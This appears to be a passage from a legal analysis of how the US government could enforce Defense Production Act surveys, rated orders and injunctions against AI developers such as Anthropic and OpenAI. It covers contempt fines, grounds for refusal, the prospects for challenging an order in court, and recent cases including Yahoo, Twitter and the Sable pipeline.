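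Companies above either threshold would have had to notify BIS every quarter, on April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15. BIS would then have sent questions, which the company would have had to answer within 30 calendar days. The company would have had 14 days to correct incomplete answers, and another 14 if they were still incomplete. It would have had 7 days to answer follow-up questions, although it could have asked for more time. A single round of each step would have taken up to 51 days, more than half a quarter. A company with nothing further to report would still have had to confirm that for seven quarters in a row.

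BIS thought between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and estimated that the work would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, more than twenty times the burden of the chip surveys. BIS could also have asked about almost anything, because the topics of its questions "may not be limited to" those in the rule.

The two developers whose comments Bullock described focused on the workload and on how BIS would handle their information. Anthropic asked for reports twice a year, more time to answer, clearer definitions and secure storage. OpenAI asked BIS to collect only standardized information relevant to national security, and to use it solely to ensure "the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", a phrase from the executive order. That limit on use would have filled the gap in section 705(d), and OpenAI would have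 been wise to insist on it. BIS had written in the proposed rule that the government must be ready to act to make these models available to the defense industry, which a reader could take as a hint that the government might use Title I next.

Critics had called this a misuse of an emergency law. Bullock thought the text of section 705 allowed it, and pointed out that BIS had assessed the AI industry once before, in 1994. He also doubted that anyone except a covered developer could sue.

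His reading of the text is persuasive for questions about chips, capacity and military uses. The rule was easier to challenge on some of its safety questions. BIS wanted test results on whether a model could copy itself or influence "real or virtual events", and it had to show how these would help it administer a law about industrial supply. It argued that the government could not rely on models without knowing whether they were safe, and that it might need to invest in defenses against dangerous ones. A judge would probably have accepted this, because section 705 lets the President decide what information is necessary. But in June 2024 the Supreme Court had told courts, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, so BIS could no longer count on courts to defer to its reading of the Act.

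Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025, and three days later told agencies to review what they had done under it. BIS does not appear to have finalized the rule, which would have added the AI requirements as section 702.7. The copy of part 702 that BIS posts with its surveys ends at 702.6. Bullock had expected the requirements to last unless the next administration changed course.

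The repeal removed the instruction to collect AI reports, but BIS still has the power to collect them under its survey authority from section 705 and Executive Order 13603, both of which remain in force. BIS had planned to collect the reports under its existing OMB approval for industry surveys. If that approval is still current, BIS could send developers a new questionnaire without another executive order or a new rule. No later AI-specific reporting demand under the Act appears to have become public.

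The FTC's 2026 subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI rest on its separate power to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices, so they do not depend on national defense or on whether the Act is in force. Unlike part 702, the FTC's rules also include a formal procedure for asking the agency to withdraw or narrow a demand.

### A timetable for late, partial and missing answers

The table gives estimates of how long a developer could leave a survey unanswered before a judge ordered it to respond. Only the 30 days and the two-week extensions come from BIS's published practice. The other figures are guesses based on how subpoena disputes usually proceed, and BIS could well take longer.

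| Stage | Government in a hurry | Ordinary pace |
|---|---|---|
| Original deadline | Day 30 | Day 30 |
| End of two extensions | None granted | Day 58 |
| BIS serves a subpoena | Day 40 | Day 150 |
| Deadline in the subpoena passes | Day 55 | Day 180 |
| Justice Department goes to court | Day 65 | Day 300 |
| Judge orders an answer | Day 95 | Day 450 |

A developer that is merely late faces little risk if it asks for more time before the deadline and can show progress. The original deadline still applies while the request is unanswered. Two extensions would give the developer almost two months, which should be enough for most questionnaires. After that, BIS is likely to ask why the response is taking so long.

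A developer can gain more time by giving partial answers, since BIS often returns them for correction. It could answer the questions about employment and revenue in the first round, send totals where BIS wanted details in the second, and reach the fourth month without openly refusing. But BIS would return each draft with a note explaining what was missing. After the third note, nobody at the company could easily claim to have misunderstood the question, and prosecutors would have much of their evidence of willfulness.

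The certification is the more immediate danger, because an official who certifies a response as complete while knowing that it omits the company's largest training run risks a felony charge for a false statement. A developer that intends to withhold something should clearly mark the omission and explain it.

A company that does not answer the survey can still comply when the subpoena arrives, and most would. Complying would avoid contempt, but missing the survey deadline could still be an offense. If the company refuses until a judge orders it to comply, it can appeal, but it must obey in the meantime unless a court suspends the order. Handing over the documents does not necessarily end the appeal. In *Church of Scientology of California v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court allowed an appeal to continue after the government had received the disputed tapes, because a court could still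 order officials to return or destroy their copies.

If BIS sent a survey on Monday, December 7, with the usual 30 days to respond, the answer would be due on January 6, almost four weeks after most of the Act is due to lapse. The government would rely on the clause that keeps section 705 available for two years afterward. A developer might win some delay by arguing that this clause had lapsed too, but that would be a considerable risk.

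BIS is also likely to be less patient with an AI developer than with other companies. It can finish a study of additive manufacturing even if 20 of 500 companies never reply. But only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so if one of them refuses to answer a survey, BIS loses a large part of the study, and everyone involved will know which company refused.

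## Injunctions and contempt of court

A company that disobeys an injunction under section 706 is in contempt of court, and the judge can fine it for every day it does not comply. The Act's $10,000 limit does not apply to those fines, so refusal can become expensive even for a very large company. The threat of these fines works much better when the government wants access to an existing model than when it wants new engineering.

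### What the government can ask for

An injunction is easier to get than a conviction because the government does not have to persuade a jury, prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt or show that the company acted willfully. The government can also sue before the delivery date, and a chief executive's public promise to refuse would be good evidence that a violation was coming.

The government also has a wide choice of courts. Under the venue clause in the U.S. Code, it can sue where the violation occurred or wherever the company resides or does business. An AI developer with customers in every state does business almost everywhere, so the Justice Department could avoid San Francisco and file in a district where it expects a sympathetic judge. The developer could ask for a transfer, but the judge might refuse. Even a developer that wins cannot recover its court costs from the government.

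Section 706 lets a judge grant an injunction, a restraining order or an "other order". In *Porter v. Warner Holding Co.* (1946), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the same phrase in a wartime price-control law allowed judges to make violators give up their illegal gains. If a developer sold computing capacity that the government had claimed first, a judge might therefore take the profit, without a jury deciding the amount. The Court has since become stricter, and in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) it refused to let an agency recover money under a clause that mentioned only injunctions. Section 706 is broader than that clause, so *Porter* is probably still the better guide.

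### Whether the judge has to agree

Once the government shows that a company has violated the Act or is about to, relief "shall be granted without bond". Read literally, this lets the judge decide only whether there is an actual or imminent violation.

A plaintiff who obtains a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that lasts while the case continues, normally has to post a bond to compensate the defendant if the order turns out to be wrong. The general rules for federal civil cases already exempt the government from this requirement, so the words about the bond matter less than they seem to. A developer that lost commercial revenue because of a mistaken injunction would have no bond to claim against.

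The word "shall" is more important, and the Supreme Court had interpreted it before Congress passed the Act. *Hecht Co. v. Bowles* (1944) concerned a Washington department store that had broken wartime price controls. Officials checked seven of its 107 departments and found violations in all seven, including about 3,700 sales above the legal maximum. But the overcharges came to about $4,600, the store had tried hard to comply, and it corrected the mistakes at once. The trial judge refused an injunction because he thought it would do no good. An appeals court held that he had no choice, since the price-control law also provided that an order "shall be granted without bond".

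The Supreme Court disagreed. It noted that a judge could grant an "other order" instead of the one the government wanted, which implied that judges had some discretion. It also held that Congress would have said so unequivocally if it had meant to abandon centuries of practice in which judges fitted the remedy to the case. But it told judges to use their discretion "in light of the large objectives of the Act", and warned that delay or indifference could be fatal in wartime.

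When Congress wrote section 706 six years later, it copied the wartime wording almost exactly, so it probably did not intend to take away the discretion that *Hecht* had recognized.

*Starbucks Corp. v. McKinney* (2024) makes the literal reading even harder to defend, at least for preliminary injunctions. The National Labor Relations Board wanted a court to make Starbucks rehire workers it had fired during a union drive in Memphis. Lower courts had applied a relaxed test that largely accepted the Board's view of the case. The Supreme Court rejected that test. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rejects Lower Standard For Preliminary Injunctions* (2024) quotes the Court's finding that nothing in the labor statute "overcomes the presumption" in favor of the traditional test. Hinshaw's *US Supreme Court Rejects Relaxed Standard for Injunctive Relief* lists the traditional test's four requirements.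 The party asking for the order must be likely to win and likely to suffer irreparable harm without it, the balance of hardships must favor that party, and the order must be in the public interest.

The government could still argue that section 706 is different because it uses the more forceful "shall", while the labor statute lets a judge grant whatever temporary relief seems "just and proper". Skadden's *NLRB Must Satisfy Traditional Preliminary Injunction Standard* (2024) notes that some statutes change the usual test. But the Court requires a clear command from Congress, and it is hard to call these words clear when the Court found in *Hecht* that they were not.

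The government would do better to rely on the other half of *Hecht*. Law360's *U.S. High Court Finds Winter Test Appropriate for NLRB Injunctive Relief* (2024) reports that Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, in a partial dissent, accused the majority of ignoring the second part of that decision's inquiry. Even a judge who applies all four factors will probably give great weight to military need. *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008) provides the modern statement of the test. In that case, the Supreme Court lifted limits on the Navy's use of sonar in training because the Navy's interest plainly outweighed the plaintiffs'.

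Of the four factors, irreparable harm may be the most useful to an AI developer. If a competitor offers a similar model on terms the Pentagon accepts, the government will struggle to explain why it cannot wait for a full trial. The government's position is much stronger if military units already rely on the developer's model and replacing it would take months. A judge can therefore deny the injunction, but is unlikely to do so lightly during a war.

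### Injunctions under the Act so far

The government has obtained injunctions under the Act, but no reported injunction appears to have forced an unwilling supplier to fill a rated order. The known Korean War suits mostly concerned price controls, including a suit over retail beef prices before Judge Weinfeld in 1952 and a meat-price suit that Judge Hutcheson described in 1953. Both relied at least partly on section 409, which no longer exists.

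The most useful precedent is a very short opinion, *United States v. Walter Gerbron, Inc.* (1952). The company admitted that it had violated the Act but objected to a final injunction because it had started to comply after the preliminary one. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia cited *Hecht* and held that the trial judge had discretion under the Act to issue the final injunction anyway. The opinion does not identify the provisions that the company broke, but it shows that late compliance does not guarantee that a company will avoid a final injunction.

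A remark by the U.S. Supreme Court in the Grand Central Aircraft wage case also gives some support for using section 706 under Title I. The Court said that the section "applies naturally enough" to allocations of material. The remark was not necessary to the decision, but the government could usefully quote it.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Justice's First Lawsuit Enforcing a Presidential Order* (2026) describes a suit in which the government is asking a court to make a Chinese-owned buyer sell Jupiter Systems, a company whose hardware and software the US military uses. The case is less relevant here than it may seem because it arises under section 721 of the Act, which covers foreign investment and has its own enforcement clause.

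The other dispute involves Sable Offshore, a Texas oil company that wanted to restart a pipeline in California. The Energy Department ordered it to do so under the Act. In August 2026 Judge Stephen Wilson ruled that the order overrode conflicting state law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge allows controversial oil company to continue pumping, strips California of oversight* (2026). Because Sable wanted to obey, the ruling is little guide to how a court would treat a company that refused. Wilson also fined Sable almost $1.5 million for violating a consent decree, a court order to which the parties had agreed, even though the President supported the company on the main issue.

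### From refusal to a contempt finding

The government starts by filing an application, usually with a request for a preliminary injunction. In an emergency it can ask for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can issue within a day or two. The order normally lasts up to 14 days. Judges use restraining orders mainly to keep things as they are, so an order requiring a developer to deliver a model would be unusual.

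The company can appeal an injunction immediately. As with a subpoena order, it must obey in the meantime unless a court grants a stay suspending the injunction. If it neither obeys nor obtains a stay, the government asks the judge to hold it in contempt.

A surveillance dispute between Yahoo and the government in 2007 and 2008 went through most of these steps. The government had directed Yahoo to help it monitor people it believed were abroad, and Yahoo thought the law behind the directives was unconstitutional. *Declaration of Matthew G. Olsen* gives the Justice Department's account of what happened next. On November 8, 2007, the day Yahoo received the directives, its lawyer wrote that the company would not help without a court order. On November 21, the government went to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which handles such cases in secret. After five months of written arguments,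 Judge Reggie Walton ordered Yahoo on April 25, 2008, to comply "forthwith".

The surveillance law had expired in February 2008, but Walton still ordered Yahoo to obey in April. Yahoo told the government on May 6 that it would not start until the court had ruled on a stay. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *In re Directives to Yahoo Inc* docket shows that on May 9 the government asked for a contempt order and Walton denied the stay. Five days later Yahoo filed a report on its compliance. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Directives to Yahoo*, the company lost its appeal on August 22, more than three months after it had given in.

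A case against Twitter moved much faster because it began with a search warrant, which, unlike a subpoena under the Act, is already a court order. According to Judge Pan's opinion in *In re Sealed Case* (2023), prosecutors investigating the 2020 election wanted data from Donald Trump's account by January 27, 2023. Twitter did not challenge the warrant, but it refused to hand anything over until the judge had considered its objection to a separate order barring it from telling Trump about the warrant. Prosecutors moved for contempt on February 2, and the judge found Twitter in contempt at a hearing five days later.

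The judge did not rule on Twitter's objection until March 3, three weeks after the company had handed over the data. The appeals court held that she could enforce the warrant first. A developer that objects to the rated order itself is in a better position, because a judge has to consider whether the order is valid before deciding that the government is likely to win. But if its main objection is to a side issue, such as secrecy, it may have to comply before a court hears that objection.

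These estimates show how long each step might take for an AI developer. They are guesses informed by the two cases.

| Step | Government in a hurry | Ordinary pace |
|---|---|---|
| From refusal to application | 3 days | 45 days |
| From application to preliminary injunction | 14 days | 75 days |
| Rulings on a stay, in the trial and appeals courts | 5 days | 21 days |
| From contempt motion to contempt finding | 7 days | 30 days |
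| From contempt finding to first fine | 1 day | 7 days |
| Total | 30 days | 178 days |

Yahoo's compliance report came 188 days after the directives. An appeal can easily take longer than any of these steps, so a developer that is denied a stay will probably have to choose between obeying and paying fines before its appeal is decided.

### Civil and criminal contempt

Civil contempt is meant to make a party obey. The judge announces a penalty and imposes it only if the party still does not comply. Fines stop when the party complies. A judge can also jail an individual, such as the executive who controls access to the model, until that person obeys. The federal appeals court in Washington requires clear and convincing evidence that the party violated an unambiguous order, which is a high standard for a civil case but lower than the one for a crime.

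Criminal contempt punishes disobedience that has already happened, so a defendant who later obeys can still be punished. The prosecution must prove willful defiance beyond a reasonable doubt, and the defendant has a right to a jury if the punishment is serious.

The Act's $10,000 limit doesn't apply to either kind of contempt, because contempt is an offense against the court's order rather than against the Act. The general contempt statute, 18 U.S.C. 401, lets a court impose a fine or imprisonment "at its discretion" and sets no maximum. Another statute limits an individual's fine to $1,000 and imprisonment to six months when the contempt is also a crime, as it might well be here. But those limits don't apply to contempt of orders issued in suits the government brings, which would include any suit under section 706.

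*United States v. United Mine Workers* (1947) involved both civil and criminal contempt. The government had taken over the coal mines, and the miners' union went on strike despite a restraining order. The Supreme Court allowed a fine of $700,000, roughly $10 million in today's money, and a further $2.8 million if the union did not promptly comply. The union's president had to pay $10,000 himself.

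Defying a judge is more dangerous than defying an agency. A developer that refuses an invalid rated order commits no crime, but one that defies an injunction can be convicted of criminal contempt, and that conviction can stand even if the injunction should never have been issued. Civil contempt penalties are generally thrown out if an appeals court overturns the injunction. In *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967), the Supreme Court upheld contempt convictions of civil rights marchers who had ignored an injunction of doubtful validity instead of first challenging it in court.

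An injunction also binds a company's officers and employees who know about it. An engineer can still resign, but one who stays and secretly sabotages the work could personally be held in contempt.

### How large daily fines can become

In the Twitter case, the judge adopted the prosecutors' suggestion of a $50,000 fine for the first day, doubling every day. She noted that Twitter had sold for more than $40 billion. Twitter's lawyer had said the company could deliver the records by 5 p.m. on February 7, but it sent only some of them. It finished 51 hours late, at 8:06 p.m. on February 9. The fine increased at midnight, so the judge counted three days, for a total of $350,000 ($50,000 + $100,000 + $200,000).

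In general, the total after *n* days is $50,000 × (2ⁿ − 1).

| Day | Fine for that day | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 3 | $200,000 | $350,000 |
| 7 | $3.2 million | $6.35 million |
| 10 | $25.6 million | $51.15 million |
| 14 | $409.6 million | $819.15 million |
| 23 | $209.7 billion | $419.4 billion |

By day 23, the total would exceed Anthropic's February valuation of $380 billion. Twitter pointed out on appeal that after about a month it would have owed more than the world's annual economic output.

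The appeals court upheld the fine but wrote that such a schedule "generally would be improper without an upper limit on the daily fine". It made an exception partly because Twitter had never objected to the formula and had promised to comply the same day. An AI developer's lawyers would object to such a formula. Pan listed more typical fines of $50,000 a day for a company owned by a foreign state, the same for several very large banks, and $25,000 a day for Philip Morris.

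If a judge used the Twitter schedule but capped it at $1 million a day, the fine would reach the cap on the sixth day and total $26.55 million after 30 days. A leading developer could pay $1 million a day for a long time. But a civil fine is meant to make the company comply, so a judge who saw the company treating it as a business expense could raise the cap or sanction the executives.

The proposed fine against Yahoo would have grown more slowly. The Department of Justice asked for at least $250,000 a day in its *Government's Motion for an Order of Civil Contempt*, with the amount doubling each week. The total would have been $1.75 million after one week, about $26 million after four, and almost $7.2 billion after 12, which is about what the NZ Herald reported as Yahoo's 2008 revenue. If Yahoo had resisted until it lost its appeal, it would have owed more than $50 billion.

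Yahoo never paid these fines. The government wanted them to begin only if the court denied a stay and Yahoo did not start complying within 24 hours. This was the government's request, not a ruling, and a judge might have set a lower figure or added a cap. Still, it shows how little time a company may have to comply once a court denies a stay.

Twitter's contempt case suggests that a company that deliberately delays complying with an order can't count on a good-faith defense. Twitter argued that it had acted in good faith and substantially complied with a warrant. The appeals court has never decided whether that is a defense to civil contempt, but even if it is, the company must show that it took "all reasonable steps within [its] power". Twitter had raised many of its questions about the warrant only after missing the deadline. A developer with honest doubts about what an order requires should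 raise them well before the work is due.

### When the order requires skilled work

Yahoo and Twitter had to hand over data they already held or could collect. A judge would find it much harder to make a developer retrain a model well. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to order work they would have to supervise closely, and federal rules require an injunction to describe "in reasonable detail" what a party must do. An instruction to "use best efforts" would give the developer a great deal of discretion.

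Suppose a judge orders a developer to produce, by the end of March, a version of its model that no longer refuses lawful military requests. The developer delivers the model on time, but it still refuses one request in five and makes more factual errors than the commercial version. The developer may have put its weakest team on the project. Or it may have tried hard and failed, because retraining a model to change one behavior can damage others. Some of its best engineers may have quit rather than do the work.

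To show that a failure was deliberate, the government would look at how the developer used its resources. If the developer gave the project a tenth of the computing power it normally uses for a comparable model, skipped its usual tests and ignored a fix that its own staff recommended, a judge could well conclude that it failed on purpose. Messages between engineers could settle the question. Without such evidence, the government would have to prove that a complicated technical project should have gone better, and the people who know most about the project would work for the developer.

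The government can make a violation easier to prove by seeking an order that requires results instead of effort. The order might require the model to complete 95% of the tasks in an agreed test, and require the developer to submit weekly progress reports and let an independent expert inspect the training. If the model scores 80%, the violation is plain, and the developer then has to show that it took all reasonable steps. But a developer could train the model to pass the test and still leave it unreliable in the field. A court also cannot hold a company in contempt for failing to do something impossible.

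Judges have supervised technical work before, but the work went slowly. In *United States v. Microsoft*, a 2002 judgment required Microsoft to license the specifications that let other companies' servers work with Windows, and three experts monitored its compliance. The documentation was so late and incomplete that provisions due to expire in 2007 remained in force until 2011, even though Microsoft had agreed to the terms and had hundreds of people working on the project. A developer that objects to the work on principle could probably take at least as long, and a military model delivered after four years is of little use.

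Large fines may also be harder to impose for this kind of disobedience. *United Mine Workers v. Bagwell* (1994) arose after a Virginia judge fined a union tens of millions of dollars for hundreds of violations of a detailed injunction governing a strike. The Supreme Court held that $52 million of these fines were criminal, so the union should have had a jury trial. It distinguished them from a daily fine for failing to do one specific thing. An injunction that regulated how a developer staffed, trained and tested a model would be much more like the one in *Bagwell* than an order to do one specific thing.

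The closest precedent for compelled software work is a 2016 case in which a magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone, which would have meant writing new software. Apple objected, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way in, so no one had to judge the quality of the result. Rozenshtein points out that a magistrate judge in New York refused a similar request because Congress had chosen not to give the government that power. He thinks the Defense Production Act would give the government a stronger legal basis because it expressly allows compulsion, but that courts might still hesitate to make a company build something at odds with its own product.

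An order to provide access to an existing model avoids most of these difficulties. A judge can require a developer to activate specified government accounts by 5 p.m. on Tuesday, with the same version, speed and usage limits that its largest commercial customers get. The court can easily check whether the accounts work by the deadline. If the developer quietly slows the service down, the government can compare it with what other customers receive. Daily fines suit this kind of order, and a developer might have to comply within days of losing its request for a stay.

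Even if the developer delivered exactly the model that an access order described, the model might still refuse some military tasks because of its original training. The government could then ask the court to order retraining, or ask for a copy of the model's weights so that its own engineers could retrain it. A judge can enforce an order to hand over a file much more easily than an order to do good research, so a developer that successfully resists retraining may then face a demand for the weights.

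## Whether a company could lawfully refuse, and how it could test an order

A company can lawfully refuse a Title I order only if the order is invalid or the DPAS regulations permit refusal. An AI developer would probably lose in court if it denied the government priority access to a model it already sells. It would have a real chance of winning if the government demanded that model without usage restrictions, and a better chance if the government demanded that the model be retrained. Suing early is usually safer than refusing and waiting to be prosecuted.

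### Grounds for rejecting a rated order

Section 700.13(c) of DPAS has long given suppliers five optional grounds for rejecting a rated order. Two matter most to a developer. As Rozenshtein quotes the rule, a company may reject an order if the buyer is "unwilling or unable to meet regularly established terms of sale or payment", or if the order is for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed".

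A third ground covers items that a company makes only for its own use, if it has filled no orders for them in the past two years. A developer could use this to protect a model that only its own staff can access. But if it has sold limited access to a few partners, it must accept rated orders up to the amount it sold. The other two grounds, which cover orders from private buyers that make the item themselves and orders that conflict with another Commerce rule, would rarely help.

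The listed grounds for refusal include neither a moral objection nor a belief that the product is too dangerous for the intended use. A developer with either concern has to express it as a term of sale or as a limit on what it supplies.

All five grounds apply only if Commerce does not direct otherwise. The Pentagon cannot remove them by itself, but it can ask Commerce to direct the company to accept the order. If Commerce did so, the company would have to argue that the Act or the Constitution forbids the order. It could also ask Commerce for an exception because of unusual hardship, but it must keep complying while Commerce considers the request unless Commerce agrees in writing to a pause. The request is therefore mainly useful for creating a record for a later lawsuit.

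### Priority access to an existing model

The government's position is strongest when it only wants its order filled ahead of other customers' orders. Rozenshtein notes that agencies already use the priority power to buy software and IT services. If the developer sells the model to other customers and the government accepts the usual price and terms, no DPAS exception applies.

The developer might cite section 101(b), which requires findings of scarcity and hardship before the President controls the general distribution of a material. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, wrote in 2021 that section 101(b) limits the powers in section 101. Its 2026 opinion, *Preemptive Effect of Defense Production Act Order on State Law*, slightly supports the developer's argument because it withdrew that statement only for a separate power over energy supplies.

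Even so, giving one customer priority does not control a market. The company would have a stronger argument if an order took so much computing capacity that ordinary customers lost access. The government could probably show that the capacity was scarce, but would have a harder time showing that the model was scarce, since software costs almost nothing to copy.

### The same model without usage restrictions

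If the government wants the same model but rejects contract terms that prohibit certain military uses, its best argument is that it is asking for an existing product on different terms. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was "a purely contractual limit" that the company could not enforce technologically.

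Under DPAS, that argument leaves the company with a plausible ground for rejection, however the restrictions are classified, until Commerce removes it. If the restrictions are terms of sale, the company may reject a buyer that will not accept them. If they are part of the product, the buyer wants an item the company does not supply.

The government's best reply is that the terms are not "regularly established". According to Lin's order, by January 2026 the policy for the Pentagon's platforms had fewer restrictions than the commercial one and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations. Terms that a company negotiates with each customer look less regular than a price list. Anthropic could answer that its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare had never changed. A developer that had already waived the disputed restriction for someone else would have a much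 weaker case.

If Commerce issued a directive, the company could cite section 707. As printed in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title, the section forbids a supplier to impose "different terms and conditions" on rated orders than on comparable ones. A ban on worse terms suggests that the supplier may keep its ordinary terms. No court appears to have considered this argument, but Commerce could not remove it by directive because it rests on the statute.

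The government might avoid the DPAS exceptions for rated orders by using its allocation power instead. The President may allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary or appropriate, and one condition could be that the developer drops its restrictions. The developer would reply that allocating means dividing up a limited supply, so the conditions must concern how the government divides it.

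A company could also cite DPAS's allocation policy. Commerce is supposed to allocate only when priority orders cannot meet the need or would cause severe disruption, and to spread the burden fairly among suppliers. An order aimed at a single developer is hard to reconcile with that policy, particularly if its competitors offer similar models without the restriction.

Either side would have a nearly even chance of winning. The allocation clause is broad, which favors the government, but no court has used it to rewrite the terms on which an unwilling company sells its product.

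### A retrained model

The government would find an order to retrain a model harder to defend, although some of the Act's text would help its case. Title I lets the President require anyone he finds capable of performing a contract to accept it, whether or not they already sell the item. The Act also defines "services" as any effort needed for, or incidental to, the development or production of an industrial resource or critical technology item, or for other national defense programs.

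The Office of Legal Counsel relied on that definition when it advised the Energy Department about an oil pipeline. It concluded that the President can allocate "productive capacity itself" and therefore compel production. On that reading, he could allocate several months of a developer's engineering work.

The opinion does not bind courts, and its examples demand less of a company than retraining would. In one, *Johnson v. Tyson Foods* (2022), a Texas trial judge held that the allocation power let the President require meat plants to stay open during the pandemic, but those plants were still making their usual product. In another case that year, *Glenn v. Tyson Foods*, the federal appeals court covering Texas found that the government had given Tyson strong encouragement at most, not an order.

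The developer also has a good textual argument against compelled acceptance. The statute allows it "for the purpose of assuring such priority", which suggests a power to put defense orders ahead of others rather than a general power to commission new products. Title I excludes employment contracts, so the government could not order engineers to stay and do the retraining.

Anthropic already makes Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, which could weaken the claim that retraining is a service the company does not perform. The government could say that adapting models for the military is already part of Anthropic's business and that it only wants a different adaptation. A developer that sells only one standard model could make the DPAS objection more convincingly.

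#### Major questions and compelled speech

The developer would probably invoke the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency exercises a power of vast economic or political significance. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court had recently used it to strike down the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs. The government would reply that Congress plainly authorized compulsion in this Act, and that one contract with one company is not a major question. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing only for himself, also said in 2025 that the doctrine does not apply to national security.

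The developer should focus on how much power the government claims, since the value of a single order may be modest. If Title I lets officials redesign an AI model, it would seem to let them redesign any other product too. That argument might persuade a judge who already doubts the government's reading, but it is unlikely to win the case on its own.

A First Amendment claim is less predictable. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding sites expressing a message she rejected. A developer could argue that training a model also involves deciding what to express. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court recognized some algorithmic curation as protected expression, but Rozenshtein notes that several justices doubted how far that protection extended.

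The government would argue that it wants a tool for analysis or targeting, and that nobody will mistake the output for the developer's opinion. The developer's claim is therefore stronger if the government wants to change how a model answers moral questions than if it wants the model to identify vehicles in drone footage.

Lin's August ruling for Anthropic held that the company's public statements about its restrictions were protected speech, but it did not hold that training a model or refusing to sell one is speech, so it leaves that question open. Her reasoning would help a company more if officials had issued the order to punish it for criticizing them. The government would then have to show that it would have issued the same order anyway, which should be easier when the military really needs the model.

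#### What Apple's dispute with the FBI adds

Apple made similar arguments in its 2016 iPhone dispute with the FBI. It estimated that writing the software would take six to ten engineers between two and four weeks, and claimed that making it write the code would be compelled speech. The California judge never decided either point.

The comparison with Apple's case is limited because the FBI relied on the All Writs Act, which lets courts issue orders to support their other powers. Under that law, judges consider how closely a company is connected to the case and how heavy the burden would be. Title I includes neither test, so a developer would not have two of Apple's best arguments.

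Apple also had a procedural advantage because the court order gave it five business days to object if it thought compliance would be unreasonably burdensome. It could therefore decline to start work without defying the judge. A developer that receives a rated order has to find its own way to bring an objection before a court.

### The 2026 rulings on the Sable pipeline

The main recent litigation over Title I concerns the order for Sable Offshore to restart its California pipeline. Energy Secretary Chris Wright issued the order on March 13, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Directs Sable Offshore to Restore the Santa Ynez Unit* (2026). Sable had asked for it the previous December and restarted the pipeline on March 14.

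Three judges have since disagreed, at least in emphasis, about what such an order does. In April, Judge Donna Geck of the state court in Santa Barbara refused to lift an injunction against the restart. The Los Angeles Times' *California judge rebukes Trump-backed plan that bypasses state authority* (2026) reported her reasoning that a company under an order must still obey other laws.

*Feds Gain Ground In Energy Permit Turf War With States* (Goldberg, 2026) describes the two federal rulings that followed. In July, Judge Dolly Gee dismissed Sable's suit against Santa Barbara County over permits. She treated the Act as a way to prioritize some contracts over others, and found that Sable had not identified any existing contracts that would have to take lower priority.

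Judge Stephen Wilson read the Act much more broadly in August. The blog Bud's Offshore Energy quotes him as writing that it gives the President "substantial discretionary power to compel private industry". The Santa Barbara Independent's *Trump White House Trumps State of California in Fight over Sable Offshore* (2026) reported that he also rejected California's argument that the facts did not justify using the Act.

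Given that part of Wilson's ruling, an unwilling developer should not expect a judge to examine closely whether the military really needs its model. The ruling helps the government less on the question of what it can make a company do, because Sable wanted to run an existing pipeline, which is much closer to providing access to an existing model than to training a new version.

Gee's approach would help a developer more. If the dispute is about how the military may use a model, and not about whose order is filled first, the priority power seems irrelevant. But her ruling was narrow, and she did not decide whether the Act overrides local permits. James Coleman, a law professor whom Goldberg interviewed, was not certain that the two federal judges disagreed.

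On August 20, California appealed Wilson's refusal to block the order. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *State of California v. Wright*, last updated in mid-November, shows no decision from the appeals court. That court's decisions bind federal trial judges in California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, so a broad ruling for the government would weaken a developer's position there even though the case is only about oil.

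### Whether a court will hear the company first

A company can test whether an order is valid without first disobeying it. In *Abbott Laboratories v. Gardner* (1967), the Supreme Court let drug makers challenge a labeling rule before the government enforced it, because they otherwise had to choose between expensive compliance and the risk of penalties. In *Sackett v. EPA* (2012), it let an Idaho couple immediately challenge an order to restore wetlands on their property. A developer facing a rated order has a similar choice between complying and risking penalties.

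Both cases relied on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general law on how agencies act and how courts review them. Section 709 of the Defense Production Act exempts regulations under that Act from part of the APA, sections 551 to 559 of title 5, which cover matters such as rulemaking and hearings. But section 709 does not mention sections 701 to 706, which allow judicial review.

The history supports a narrow reading of the exemption. The original section 709 excluded action under the Act from nearly all of the APA, including its provisions on judicial review. Congress replaced that language in 1992. A court would probably conclude that it can now review an order under the APA, and California is relying on the APA in its own suit.

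The Office of Legal Counsel argues that the APA still does not let a court review whether an order is necessary, because Title I leaves that to what the President "shall deem" necessary or appropriate. It relies on *Webster v. Doe* (1988), in which the Supreme Court held that similar wording prevented APA review of the CIA director's decision to fire an employee. The argument is strong on military need, but a judge could still decide whether "allocate" includes retraining a model. The Court in *Webster* also let the employee's constitutional claims proceed.

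A company's options also depend on who signs the order. The APA does not apply to the President personally, so a company that received an order from him would try to sue the officials carrying it out. If the court would not apply the APA to them either, the company would need a constitutional claim or would have to show that the officials had acted far outside their powers. Judge Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that officials had acted far outside their powers, even though the company won most of its case.

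The government could also argue that a dispute over a purchase order belongs in the Court of Federal Claims, which mainly awards money and could not readily block the order. The developer would answer that it never agreed to a contract and is challenging a legal duty. If the order came from a defense contractor, the developer might first have to ask the Commerce Department for a ruling, so that it had a government decision to challenge.

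A threat without an order is harder to challenge in court. If an official says the government might use the Act but doesn't specify what the company must deliver, a judge will probably call the case premature. This may not apply if officials are using the threat to suppress speech.

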